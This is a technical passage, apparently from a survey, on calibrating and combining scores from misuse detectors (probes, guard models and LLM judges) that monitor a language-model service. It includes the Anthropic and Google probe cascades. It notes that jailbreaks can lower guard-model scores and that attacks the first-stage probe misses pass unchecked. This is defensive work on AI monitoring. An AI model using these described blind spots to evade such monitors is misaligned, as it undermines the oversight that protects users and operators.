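The second term is zero only when $p=q$, so a detector gets the best score by predicting the true frequency. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a detector for separating misuse from benign messages, since $q(1-q)$ is small when $q$ is close to 0 or 1. But it can also be misleading when misuse is rare, because a detector that predicted zero for every message at the example service would get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001.

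Speaker-recognition researchers use a measure that avoids this. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a cost for systems that put out log-likelihood ratios. Researchers now call it $C_{llr}$. In the terms used here it is

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{misuse}}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{benign}}\log_2\left(1+LR\right)\right]$$

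The measure averages the penalties for misuse and benign messages separately, then gives the two averages equal weight, however rare misuse is. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. The guard model's ratio of 10 for X incurs a penalty of 0.14 if X is misuse and 3.46 if it is benign. Brümmer and du Preez interpret the measure as an expected loss over a range of applications, and split it into one part for poor separation of the two groups and another for poor calibration.

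To split $C_{llr}$ into calibration loss and discrimination loss, researchers usually run pool adjacent violators on the test scores themselves, which gives the lowest $C_{llr}$ that any order-preserving correction could reach. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) uses the gap between this minimum and the actual value to measure how much of $C_{llr}$ comes from miscalibration. For a misuse monitor, the split would show whether a detector needs a new calibration curve or is itself too weak.

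### How well calibrated are language models as moderators?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on up to 11 public test sets each. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% on models' responses, by MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

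Temperature scaling helped only a little when the temperature was fitted on labels from a different dataset. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it for all the other data. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Labels from the benchmark being tested worked better. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from one benchmark's training data cut Llama Guard's ECE on that benchmark's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature cut it only to 26.0%. The search for the best temperature went no higher than 5, which may have limited the gains.

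They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and divides each verdict's probability by that verdict's probability on the empty input. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models tested, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method treats an empty message as equally likely to be safe and unsafe, which suits a balanced benchmark much better than real traffic. If the guard model G gave "unsafe" a probability of 5% on an empty input, contextual calibration would raise X from 0.62 to 0.97.

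*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature of 9.0 reduces a stated probability of 99.9% to 68%. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on held-out items.

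Scaling did not change the models' verdicts or the order in which their confidence ranked the items. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the benign items. Its ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, largely because the scaled probabilities were close to 50% and the model was right only 54% of the time. Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, these ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but were worse at identifying wrong verdicts. A service that needs both a low ECE and a way to identify wrong verdicts would do better to rank by the token probabilities and calibrate them.

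Hu concludes that a service can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a held-out set. This holds if a single temperature can fit the held-out set and the set has the same mix of harmful and benign content as the service's traffic. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so the scaled probabilities are correct for a stream with that proportion of harmful messages.

### Correcting for a different base rate

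Calibration sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic, because nobody wants to label 10,000 messages to find one example. If the set has a base rate of $\pi_0$ and the service has $\pi_1$, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

On a balanced set, the guard model's ratio of 10 gives X odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Multiplying those odds by 1/9,999 gives about 1 to 1,000, or 0.1%. With Platt scaling, the correction subtracts 9.21, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from $b$. The correction does not change the order of the messages.

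In the threat-score study, the intrusion detector Suricata gave almost random scores on recorded network traffic, and after calibration every packet had a probability of about 50%. Yousef and colleagues warn that an analyst who sees a Suricata score of 0 out of 5 could wrongly dismiss a 50% threat. But the 50% comes from their calibration samples, which had equal numbers of malicious and benign packets. It is nearly right for that recording, where 46.8% of the test packets were malicious. If only 1 in 10,000 packets were malicious, the same uninformative score would mean a probability of 0.01%.

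The correction fails if the distribution of scores within either class has changed as well. Suppose a new style of jailbreak lowers the guard model's scores, so that only 0.4% of misuse messages fall in X's band instead of 4%. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 1, and the true probability is 0.01%, but the formula still gives 0.1%. More misuse also receives low scores that the service considers safe. A change in benign traffic, such as a new group of customers who write about crime, can also alter the ratio.

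The study by Liu and colleagues contains some evidence of such a shift. They measured ECE on plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and on prompts from the same benchmark that use jailbreak attacks:

| Guard model | ECE on plain harmful requests | ECE on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
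| Aegis Guard Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |

The error rose sharply for three of the six models. The two sets contain different requests, so jailbreak wording may not explain the whole difference. WildGuard's result is the most informative because it still classified the jailbreaks well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines the TPR with the share of alerts that are correct) of 92.8%. At that score, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the 34.9% error. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. This would happen if the attacks lowered WildGuard's scores without pushing most of them below 0.5. In that case, a curve fitted on plain requests would give the jailbreaks probabilities that are too low, and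 changing the base rate would not fix the problem.

### The threshold that costs imply

A calibrated probability lets the service derive a threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Let $C_{\text{alert}}$ be the cost of a false alert, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a misuse message, and $p$ the probability of misuse. If correct decisions cost nothing, raising an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alert}}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. An alert is the cheaper choice when

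$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alert}}}{C_{\text{alert}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss costs 499 times as much as a false alert, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. Message X would raise an alert on the probe (0.4%) and the judge (0.25%), but not on the guard model (0.1%). The equivalent rule for likelihood ratios is

$$LR > \frac{C_{\text{alert}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{9{,}999}{499}\approx 20$$

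Both forms depend on the base rate. If the service applied the 0.2% threshold to probabilities from a balanced benchmark, every message with a likelihood ratio above 0.002 would raise an alert, and those messages are probably most of the traffic. The rule also doesn't account for how many alerts the reviewers can read. With the normal distributions assumed earlier for the probe, it would produce about 2,300 false alerts a day.

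Costs and base rates can also change which detector is best. Hu compares moderators by the cost $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi\lambda\,(1-\text{TPR})$, where $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alert. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of benign items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%, which made it much better on the balanced benchmark. But at the example service's base rate, OLMo would have the lower cost unless a miss cost more than about 1,900 times as much as a false alert. Both comparisons use the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. With calibrated scores, the service could adjust each model's threshold before comparing them, which might change the ranking.

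### Calibrating one score or several together

The service could fit a curve for each detector or feed all the scores into one logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{misuse}\mid s_P,s_G,s_J)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s_P,s_G,s_J)} = b + a_P s_P + a_G s_G + a_J s_J$$

Yousef and colleagues call this multi-score calibration. The fit sets the weights, so the scores don't need to be put on the same scale beforehand, and a detector that adds nothing gets a weight near zero. In the network recording, Suricata had almost no effect on the joint fit, which matched the results of the other detector, Kitsune, alone.

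The simulations compared calibrating two scores jointly with calibrating each separately. Measured by the square root of the Brier score, joint calibration beat both separate calibrations in at least 80% of settings with small samples, and in almost all settings with more than 40 examples per class. But the true probability for each pair of scores is also known in a simulation. Measured by distance from that probability, joint calibration beat both in fewer than 7% of settings, or 9% when the regression also used squares and products of the scores.

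The two results are compatible. A second detector that helps separate misuse from benign messages can improve the Brier score even if the resulting probabilities are less exact. The other measure compares each method with its own target, and the probability given two scores is harder to estimate than the probability given one. The first result matters more for ranking messages in a queue. The second is important for a service that applies a cost-based threshold, because errors in the probabilities make that threshold less reliable.

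On real spam and Android malware data, the joint fit also did best except with very small samples. These cases are easy because all four detectors had AUROCs above 0.99, and the researchers call such data atypical. They also drew equal numbers from each class, which in misuse monitoring requires having already found enough misuse.

### Where the labels come from

Finding enough misuse is the main obstacle. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 2 million randomly chosen messages to find about 200 examples. On average, four of those 200 would fall in X's band on the probe. With four examples, a 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 11 to 100. The cost-based threshold of 20 lies inside that interval, so the service could not be sure whether X deserves an alert. Platt scaling narrows the interval by also using examples with other scores, but the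 narrower interval is reliable only to the extent that the Platt curve has the right shape.

Services therefore collect most of their labels from messages that have already raised an alert, which biases the estimated likelihood ratios. Suppose half of all misuse goes unnoticed because it scores too low on every detector. Then 8% of the known cases would fall in X's band on the guard model, compared with 4% of all misuse, and the likelihood ratio would appear to be 20 instead of 10. Requests written by the service's own testers avoid this bias, but real users may phrase theirs differently.

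Labels also go out of date. When an update changes a detector's scores, the service can rescore the old labelled messages, but those messages don't include attacks invented after they were labelled. Liu and colleagues note that suitable validation sets may not exist for real users' inputs, and their test with 100 labels suggests that even a small recent set from the right source is more useful than a larger one from elsewhere. Reviewing a small random sample of the messages that raised no alert would help correct for the selection, but at this base rate 10,000 such messages would contain at most about one case of misuse on average.

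## Combining the rescaled scores into one

Each of the three detectors' scores, taken alone, implies a probability of at most 0.4% that message X is misuse. The combined probability could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 50%, depending on how often the detectors agree on benign messages and on misuse. Every fusion rule relies on an assumption about this agreement, whether or not its designers state it.

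### The best score for a given false-positive rate

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing, identifies the rule that catches the most misuse at any fixed FPR. It uses the joint likelihood ratio, which compares how common a combination of scores is in the two groups:

$$\Lambda(s_P,s_G,s_J)=\frac{f_{\text{misuse}}(s_P,s_G,s_J)}{f_{\text{benign}}(s_P,s_G,s_J)}$$

The service raises an alert when $\Lambda$ is at least $\eta$, with $\eta$ set to give the target FPR. No other rule using the same scores can have a higher TPR at the same FPR.

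To prove this, suppose a rival rule has the same FPR but flags some different combinations of scores. The combinations that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags and those that only the rival flags must contain equal shares of benign messages. The share of misuse is at least $\eta$ times the benign share in the first set and less than $\eta$ times the benign share in the second, because otherwise the likelihood-ratio rule would have flagged the second set too. Switching to the rival therefore cannot catch more misuse.

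*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the lemma to justify training a jailbreak detector to approximate a likelihood ratio. The lemma's guarantee covers only the exact ratio, so an approximation still needs testing. The guarantee also applies to only one particular mix of misuse, so the rule may stop being the best when attackers change their methods.

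Normalisation would be unnecessary if we had the exact joint ratio. A strictly increasing rescaling of one detector's scores changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so $\Lambda$ stays the same. An appendix to *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (2006) also notes that some ways of combining scores do not require normalisation.

$\Lambda$ is hard to estimate. Dividing each detector's range into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations, and a service with 200 labelled examples of misuse would have none for at least 800 of them. Practical rules avoid this problem by assuming a simpler relation between the scores.

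### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Multiplying the single-detector ratios is valid if the scores are independent within each group. For X this gives

$$40 \times 10 \times 25 = 10{,}000$$

At prior odds of 1 to 9,999, the probability of misuse is 50%.

Now suppose the guard model G adds no evidence beyond the judge's. Among messages that J scores the same as X, G's score for X is equally common in misuse and benign messages, so it contributes a factor of 1. The product falls to 1,000 and the probability to 9%.

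The service can check part of the independence assumption without labelled misuse. If the detectors were independent on benign traffic, a benign message would fall in all three of X's score bands about once every 250 days. If reviewers instead find one a week, such messages are about 36 times as common as assumed. With the misuse share unchanged, the joint ratio drops to about 280 and the probability to 2.7%.

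Dependence among misuse messages can have the opposite effect. If misuse that scores high on one detector usually scores high on the others, the numerator of $\Lambda$ is larger than it would be under independence, and the true ratio is higher. Measuring this dependence requires labelled misuse.

Alternatively, each misuse message may affect only one detector, while the other two respond as they would to benign traffic. If the detectors are independent on benign messages, the joint ratio is the sum of the three single ratios minus 2, because each single ratio also counts the misuse that its detector misses. X then has a joint ratio of 73 instead of 10,000, and a probability of 0.7%. Whether to add or multiply the evidence therefore depends on whether misuse tends to trigger all the detectors or just one.

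Nandakumar and his co-researchers avoided the independence assumption in *Likelihood Ratio-Based Biometric Score Fusion* (2008). They modelled the joint scores of genuine users and of impostors as Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of several normal distributions:

$$f(\mathbf{s})=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s};\boldsymbol{\mu}_j,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_j)$$

Each component has its own weight $\pi_j$, mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ and covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_j$. The covariances capture correlation between matchers. The method also handles scores on arbitrary scales and scores with only a few possible values, such as the judge's ratings. On three biometric databases, it performed consistently well compared with common methods that rescale scores or train a classifier on them.

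A misuse monitor would have plenty of benign messages for estimating the denominator, but few misuse messages for the numerator. With three detectors, a five-component mixture has 49 free parameters. A set of 200 misuse messages would provide about four examples per parameter, and few of the 200 would lie near any given alert threshold.

### Weighted sums and logistic regression

Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In a thesis on biometric fusion, Poh (2006) treats probabilities and log-likelihood ratios as equivalent in theory but prefers log-likelihood ratios in practice because their distribution is easier to approximate. Averaging probabilities also hides strong evidence, as averaging percentiles does.

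The product rule gives each log-likelihood ratio a weight of 1. Logistic regression learns the weights from labelled messages, so it can give less weight to detectors that overlap. If it gave G and J a weight of one half each and the probe a weight of 1, X's joint ratio would be $40 \times \sqrt{10 \times 25} \approx 630$, or a probability of 6%. The regression can also take the raw scores directly, as in the multi-score calibration described earlier, which assumes that the joint log-likelihood ratio is a linear function of those scores.

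The straight line is exact if the scores are normally distributed with the same spread and correlations in both groups. For two detectors on the z-scale, with correlation $\rho$ and average scores on misuse that are $d_1$ and $d_2$ higher than on benign messages, the best weights are

$$w_1=\frac{d_1-\rho\,d_2}{1-\rho^2}\qquad w_2=\frac{d_2-\rho\,d_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the two detectors are equally good, their weights are equal, so the plain mean is the best possible rule. How much the second detector helps depends on the correlation. The table assumes $d_1=d_2=3$ and a threshold that gives the fused score an FPR of 0.1%.

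| Detectors | Correlation | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 46% |
| Two | 0 | 88% |
| Two | 0.5 | 65% |
| Two | 0.9 | 50% |

The plain mean does badly when one detector is much worse than the other. Averaging a detector with $d_1=3$ and an independent one that cannot detect misuse at all reduces the TPR from 46% to 17%. The best weighting would give the useless detector zero weight. The best weights can also be negative. With $d_1=3$, $d_2=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the second detector gets a negative weight because its score mostly reflects the noise that both detectors share. The fused score then falls when the second detector's score rises, which is hard to explain to reviewers and risky if attacks change.

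X's mean z-score is

$$\frac{3.0+4.83+4.33}{3}\approx 4.05$$

The service can't interpret this number until it knows how the mean is distributed on benign traffic. For three independent detectors with normal scores, a cut-off of 1.78 on the mean gives an FPR of 0.1%. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the same cut-off gives 1.4%, or about 14,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. The heavy tails of G and J would change the figure further. The service can correct for this by computing the fused score for every message in the benign reference set and ranking X's fused score among them, as it would for a single detector. The result then reflects any dependence and heavy tails in the reference set.

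### Weights set by hand

Designers often choose the weights themselves. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) uses designer-chosen weights to add the outputs of a trained classifier, a similarity search over known prompts and a zero-shot classifier, which works from a description of the categories without training on examples. The paper reports near-perfect results but gives the detection rate as 99.96% in one place and 99.996% in another, so the results are weak evidence for its way of combining scores.

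Weights that sound reasonable can work very badly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a framework for detecting misuse that develops gradually over a conversation. The framework tracks how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. It scales each signal from 0 to 1 and adds them with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

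This sum had an AUROC of about 0.60 on the first version of their benchmark, which has 1,200 conversations, and 0.523, barely better than chance, on a larger version with five kinds of misuse. A search over possible weights raised the AUROC to 0.784 on the test data. The search gave a weight of 0.95 to declining refusals, the signal with the smallest default weight, and zero to topic drift, so it came close to choosing a single detector.

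The rescaling may have contributed to the problem. The framework divides the drift signal by 2 and puts the refusal trend through a sigmoid, so a conversation with no trend scores 0.5 on refusals. All three signals lie between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.5 is ordinary for refusals and may be extreme for another signal. Mishra and colleagues keep the weighted sum as a diagnostic tool and use a small neural network, trained on labelled conversations, as their detector. When trained only on synthetic conversations, the network reached an AUROC of 0.919 on human-written ones.

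A service with some labelled misuse can choose the weights more carefully without training a network. The jailbreak detector in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines a classifier's score for the prompt with another's score for the response:

$$s_\lambda=\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{response}}$$

The researchers tried every $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, each with many thresholds. They discarded any pair of $\lambda$ and threshold that another pair matched or beat on both missed attacks and false alerts, then chose from the rest. The search used validation data separate from the test data, so it did not inflate the test results.

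### The maximum and the p-norm

A weighted sum can miss an attack that only one detector picks up, because ordinary scores from the others can keep the total below the alert threshold. Taking the maximum of the rescaled scores avoids this. It is a good approximation when each misuse message triggers only one detector, because the largest likelihood ratio then makes up most of the sum. For X, the probe contributes 40 of the total of 73.

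The maximum depends heavily on the rescaling. X's fused score comes from the guard model when the scores are z-scores, but from the probe when they are benign p-values, where the equivalent rule takes the smallest value.

Every additional detector also adds false alerts. Within the range of 0.1% to 0.3% given earlier for three detectors at 0.1% each, the exact rate is the sum of the three rates, minus the share of benign messages that each pair flags together, plus the share that all three flag:

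$$\text{FPR}=\alpha_P+\alpha_G+\alpha_J-\alpha_{PG}-\alpha_{PJ}-\alpha_{GJ}+\alpha_{PGJ}$$

Suppose G and J have 0.05% of benign messages in common among those they flag, each of the other two pairs has 0.01% in common, and all three have 0.01% in common. The combined FPR is then 0.24%, or 2,400 false alerts a day.

The service has to measure these overlaps on a large sample of benign traffic. In a reference set of 10,000 messages, each detector flags only about ten, too few to estimate how often two detectors agree. An ordinary correlation coefficient is not a safe substitute, because it mostly reflects typical messages, whereas false alerts come from extreme scores. Two detectors could be almost uncorrelated overall and still both flag the same rare kind of harmless message.

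*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of rule to three signals and flags a query if any of them crosses its threshold. With an FPR of 5% for each signal, the combined FPR was about 14%, close to the 14.3% that three independent signals would give. The paper also tests a stricter version that divides the allowed FPR equally among the signals, which keeps the total within the limit however much the signals overlap. If the total limit were 0.1%, each detector in the example would be allowed 0.033%. X would be even further from an alert, since its smallest p-value is four times that.

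With an exponent $r$ of at least 1 and rescaled scores $u_i$, the p-norm is

$$\|u\|_r=\left(u_P^{\,r}+u_G^{\,r}+u_J^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

An exponent of 1 gives the sum, and a very large exponent gives the maximum. The table compares X with message Y from earlier, which is at the 99.999th percentile on one detector and the 50th on the other two. The inputs are the log-scores $-\log_{10} p$, which are 5.00, 0.30 and 0.30 for Y.

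| Exponent | Message X | Message Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 7.19 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 5.02 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 5.00 |
| Maximum | 2.87 | 5.00 |

A message with three moderately rare scores ranks above a message with one extremely rare score until the exponent reaches a little under 1.5, where the order reverses. There is no general rule for choosing the exponent, so the service has to choose it using labelled data or decide which kind of message reviewers should see first.

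The p-norm also needs inputs that start at zero. With an exponent of 2, z-scores of −3 on all three detectors would give the same result as scores of +3, so a very harmless message would look suspicious. Log-scores avoid this because they are never negative.

### Fisher's method for p-values

Fisher's method combines benign p-values into a single p-value and needs no examples of misuse. On benign messages, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and $-2\ln p$ then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. For $k$ independent detectors, the sum

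$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

has $2k$ degrees of freedom. The judge's tied ratings make this only approximate in the example, but the error is on the safe side.

X's p-values of 0.135%, 1.2% and 0.4% give $F \approx 33.1$. With 6 degrees of freedom, the combined p-value is about 0.00001, so about ten benign messages a day would look at least as unusual as X. None of the three detectors would flag X on its own at an FPR of 0.1%, but Fisher's method flags it easily. The combined p-value is much larger than the product of the three p-values, which is about one in 15 million, because many other combinations of p-values have the same product or a smaller one.

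Fisher's method ranks messages in the same order as the average log-score, so, like the sum, it ranks X above Y. This order is the best possible if the detectors are independent among both benign and misuse messages, and if all their likelihood ratios rise at the same rate when scores become rarer among benign messages. A weak detector such as the perplexity filter breaks the second condition because its likelihood ratio rises more slowly, yet Fisher's method gives its rare scores the same weight as those of stronger detectors.

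Dependence affects the combined p-value more severely. If all three detectors ranked benign messages identically, a cut-off of 0.1% on Fisher's p-value would give a real FPR of 2.4%, or about 24,000 false alerts a day. Brown's correction reduces this error by adjusting the chi-squared distribution to match the variance of $F$, which includes the covariances between detectors. If each pair of $-2\ln p$ terms had a correlation of 0.5, X's combined p-value would rise from 0.001% to about 0.09%, just low enough to raise an alert at 0.1%. Ranking $F$ against the benign reference set requires no such formula, but the set must be large enough to include messages in the tail.

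The jailbreak detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* similarly combines p-values, but across messages instead of across detectors. It averages $-\log p$ over the last ten prompts, because a single small p-value can occur by chance. It computes this average for each known source of prompts and takes the smallest, so it reports a new source only if the recent prompts fit none of the known ones. A misuse monitor could likewise average $-\log p$ over one user's recent messages, but these are often about the same subject, so their p-values would not be independent either.

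### Eight rules tested on 187,000 people

The largest comparison of fusion rules comes from biometrics. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2006), in *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, tested eight rules on scores from three face systems and three fingerprint systems, using data from 187,000 people. Logistic regression and the product of likelihood ratios were the most effective.

*Studies of Biometric Fusion Executive Summary* (Watson, Ulery and colleagues) lists two other rules as equally effective: a weighted sum with optimised weights and the product of false acceptance rates. A score's false acceptance rate is the share of impostor comparisons that score at least as high, so it corresponds to the benign p-value. Multiplying these rates ranks people in the same order as Fisher's method. A rule that models only impostor scores therefore did about as well as rules that also use genuine ones.

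This is encouraging for a service with little labelled misuse, but face and fingerprint scores are probably less correlated than scores from detectors that read the same text. *Studies of Biometric Fusion* also reports that the benefit of fusion depends on the number of scores combined and their correlation. When the inputs were similar in strength and distribution, such as two index fingers scored by one matcher, the choice of rule had almost no effect on accuracy. The choice probably matters more for misuse detectors, whose strength and score distributions vary widely.

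### Anthropic's sum of two logits

The best-documented deployed example is the system from January 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues built to protect the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the system also runs a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

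From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored production traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The flagged exchanges include any real misuse the system caught, so false alerts made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

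An earlier experiment compared pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to test the defences. The detectors were a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a Haiku-based classifier and another classifier about a third the size of the Haiku-based one. Each pair's threshold flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed the fewest attacks and did much better than either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly.

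The researchers chose the best weight for each pair on the test set, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they would on new data. The bias is probably small, because they chose only one weight per pair and equal weights were already close to optimal for the pairs with a probe.

The probe's scores were also less rank-correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This fits the table above, where a second detector helps more when it is less correlated with the first. But the researchers measured correlation on attempted attacks, while a pair's false alerts depend on correlation among benign messages. They could set the threshold without knowing the benign correlation because they set it on the fused score.

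The formula adds the logits without normalising them, probably because they are already on the same scale, judging by how the researchers trained the two detectors. Both were trained to separate harmful from harmless exchanges, and for the comparison experiment the probe was trained on the probabilities that another classifier gave to the same kind of training data. If both detectors fit their training data well, both logits estimate the log-odds of the same event, so a one-unit change means the same on each. Adding them is then like adding log-likelihood ratios, apart from a constant that can be included in the threshold.

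The inference would fail if one detector were much more overconfident than the other. Doubling a detector's logits doubles its influence on the sum, even if the weights stay the same. The example service could not safely add the logits of P and G, because there is no evidence that they were trained on similar labels. For X, their logits are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but their likelihood ratios are 40 and 10. The judge's ratings could not be added either, because they are not logits.

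There is only weak evidence that the final system is more robust than its predecessor, which used two classifiers in sequence and no probe. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in the predecessor in 569,000 queries, and one in the final system in about 198,000. At the old rate they would have expected 1.7, so finding one could easily be chance. The final system also flagged slightly more production traffic, 0.050% against 0.036%, although the traffic came from different periods. The reduction in computation, roughly eightfold, is clearer.

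### Google's probe and a yes-or-no judge

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* pairs a probe with a prompted language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The language model gives only a yes or no, so there is no second score to add to the probe's. The researchers instead use the cascade described earlier, with two thresholds on the probe's score.

Such a cascade can be the best possible rule for these two outputs. Suppose a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 25 and a "no" has one of 0.5, independently of the probe, and the service requires a joint ratio of 20. The probe's ratio then has to reach 0.8 if the answer is "yes" and 40 if it is "no". If the probe's ratio is below 0.8 or at least 40, the answer can't change the decision, so the service can skip the question. More generally, the Neyman-Pearson rule takes this form whenever a higher probe score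 means a higher joint ratio for each answer.

In Google's cascade, a very high probe score is enough to raise an alert, while Anthropic's always runs the classifier before flagging anything. In both, a message with a low enough probe score never reaches the second detector, so attacks that the probe misses completely get through even if the second detector would have caught them.

The Google researchers chose the two thresholds by trying many pairs on validation data. They measured performance with a weighted error rate that counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On the test data, the selected probe alone had an error of 2.64%, and the prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an error of 2.04%. A cascade that sent roughly 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either and cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case.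 The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

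## Setting the shared threshold and keeping it valid on real traffic

The fusion rule ranks the messages, and the threshold determines how far down the ranking reviewers read. A service with reliable probabilities could set the threshold by weighing the harm of missed misuse against the harm of false alerts, but a limit on reviewers' time translates more directly into a target FPR, $\alpha$. To meet this target, the service runs held-out benign messages through the finished system and sets the threshold at the $1-\alpha$ quantile of their fused scores, as it would for a single detector. It then measures the realised FPR, which may differ from $\alpha$, as the share of messages that raise an alert in a separate sample of benign traffic.

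The held-out messages must not have been used to build any part of the system, including the normalisation. A new message can score higher than every message in the benign reference set, which no member of that set can do, so reusing the set to choose the threshold would make the threshold slightly too low.

Held-out messages from live traffic also include some misuse. At the example service, the top 0.1% of all traffic is 1,000 messages a day, and at most 100 of them can be misuse, so setting the threshold as if all traffic were benign lowers the actual FPR to 0.09% at worst. With a target of 0.01%, all 100 messages above the threshold could be misuse, so reviewers would have to remove the misuse from the top of the sample before the threshold is set.

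A cut-off that suits each detector separately rarely suits the fused score. Suppose three independent detectors have normally distributed benign scores, so a z-score cut-off of 3.09 gives each an FPR of 0.1%. If the service applied 3.09 to the mean of the three scores, it would get one false alert about every 23 days, but it would catch only 44% of misuse that averages 3 on every detector. A cut-off of 1.78 would give the mean an FPR of 0.1% and catch 98% of that misuse.

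*GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble of small neural networks that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The ensemble separated attacks from benign prompts well, but its scores were shifted relative to the default cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.92, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the benchmark had only 50 examples.

### How many benign messages the threshold needs

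At an FPR of 0.1%, about 10 messages in a sample of 10,000 benign messages score above the correct threshold, give or take 3, so the threshold depends on very few messages. The table shows the resulting uncertainty at the example service, assuming the sampled messages are unrelated and come from the same source as the live traffic.

| Benign messages in the sample | Expected above the correct threshold | False alerts a day (95% range, target 1,000) |
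|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 ± 1.4 | 120 to 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 10 ± 3.2 | 480 to 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 100 ± 10 | 810 to 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 ± 32 | 940 to 1,060 |

The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of messages above the threshold, so getting within 10% takes about 100 such messages. Checking the realised FPR adds more error. If the service sets the threshold on 10,000 messages and checks it on another 10,000, it will usually find between 3 and 20 false alerts, even when nothing has changed.

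This matters for message X, whose log-scores add up to 7.19. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier for Brown's correction, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% would be about 7.06, so X would narrowly raise an alert. But a threshold estimated from a sample of 10,000 messages could fall between about 6.6 and 7.7. X would raise an alert with about six in ten such samples, and with about nine in ten samples of 100,000 messages.

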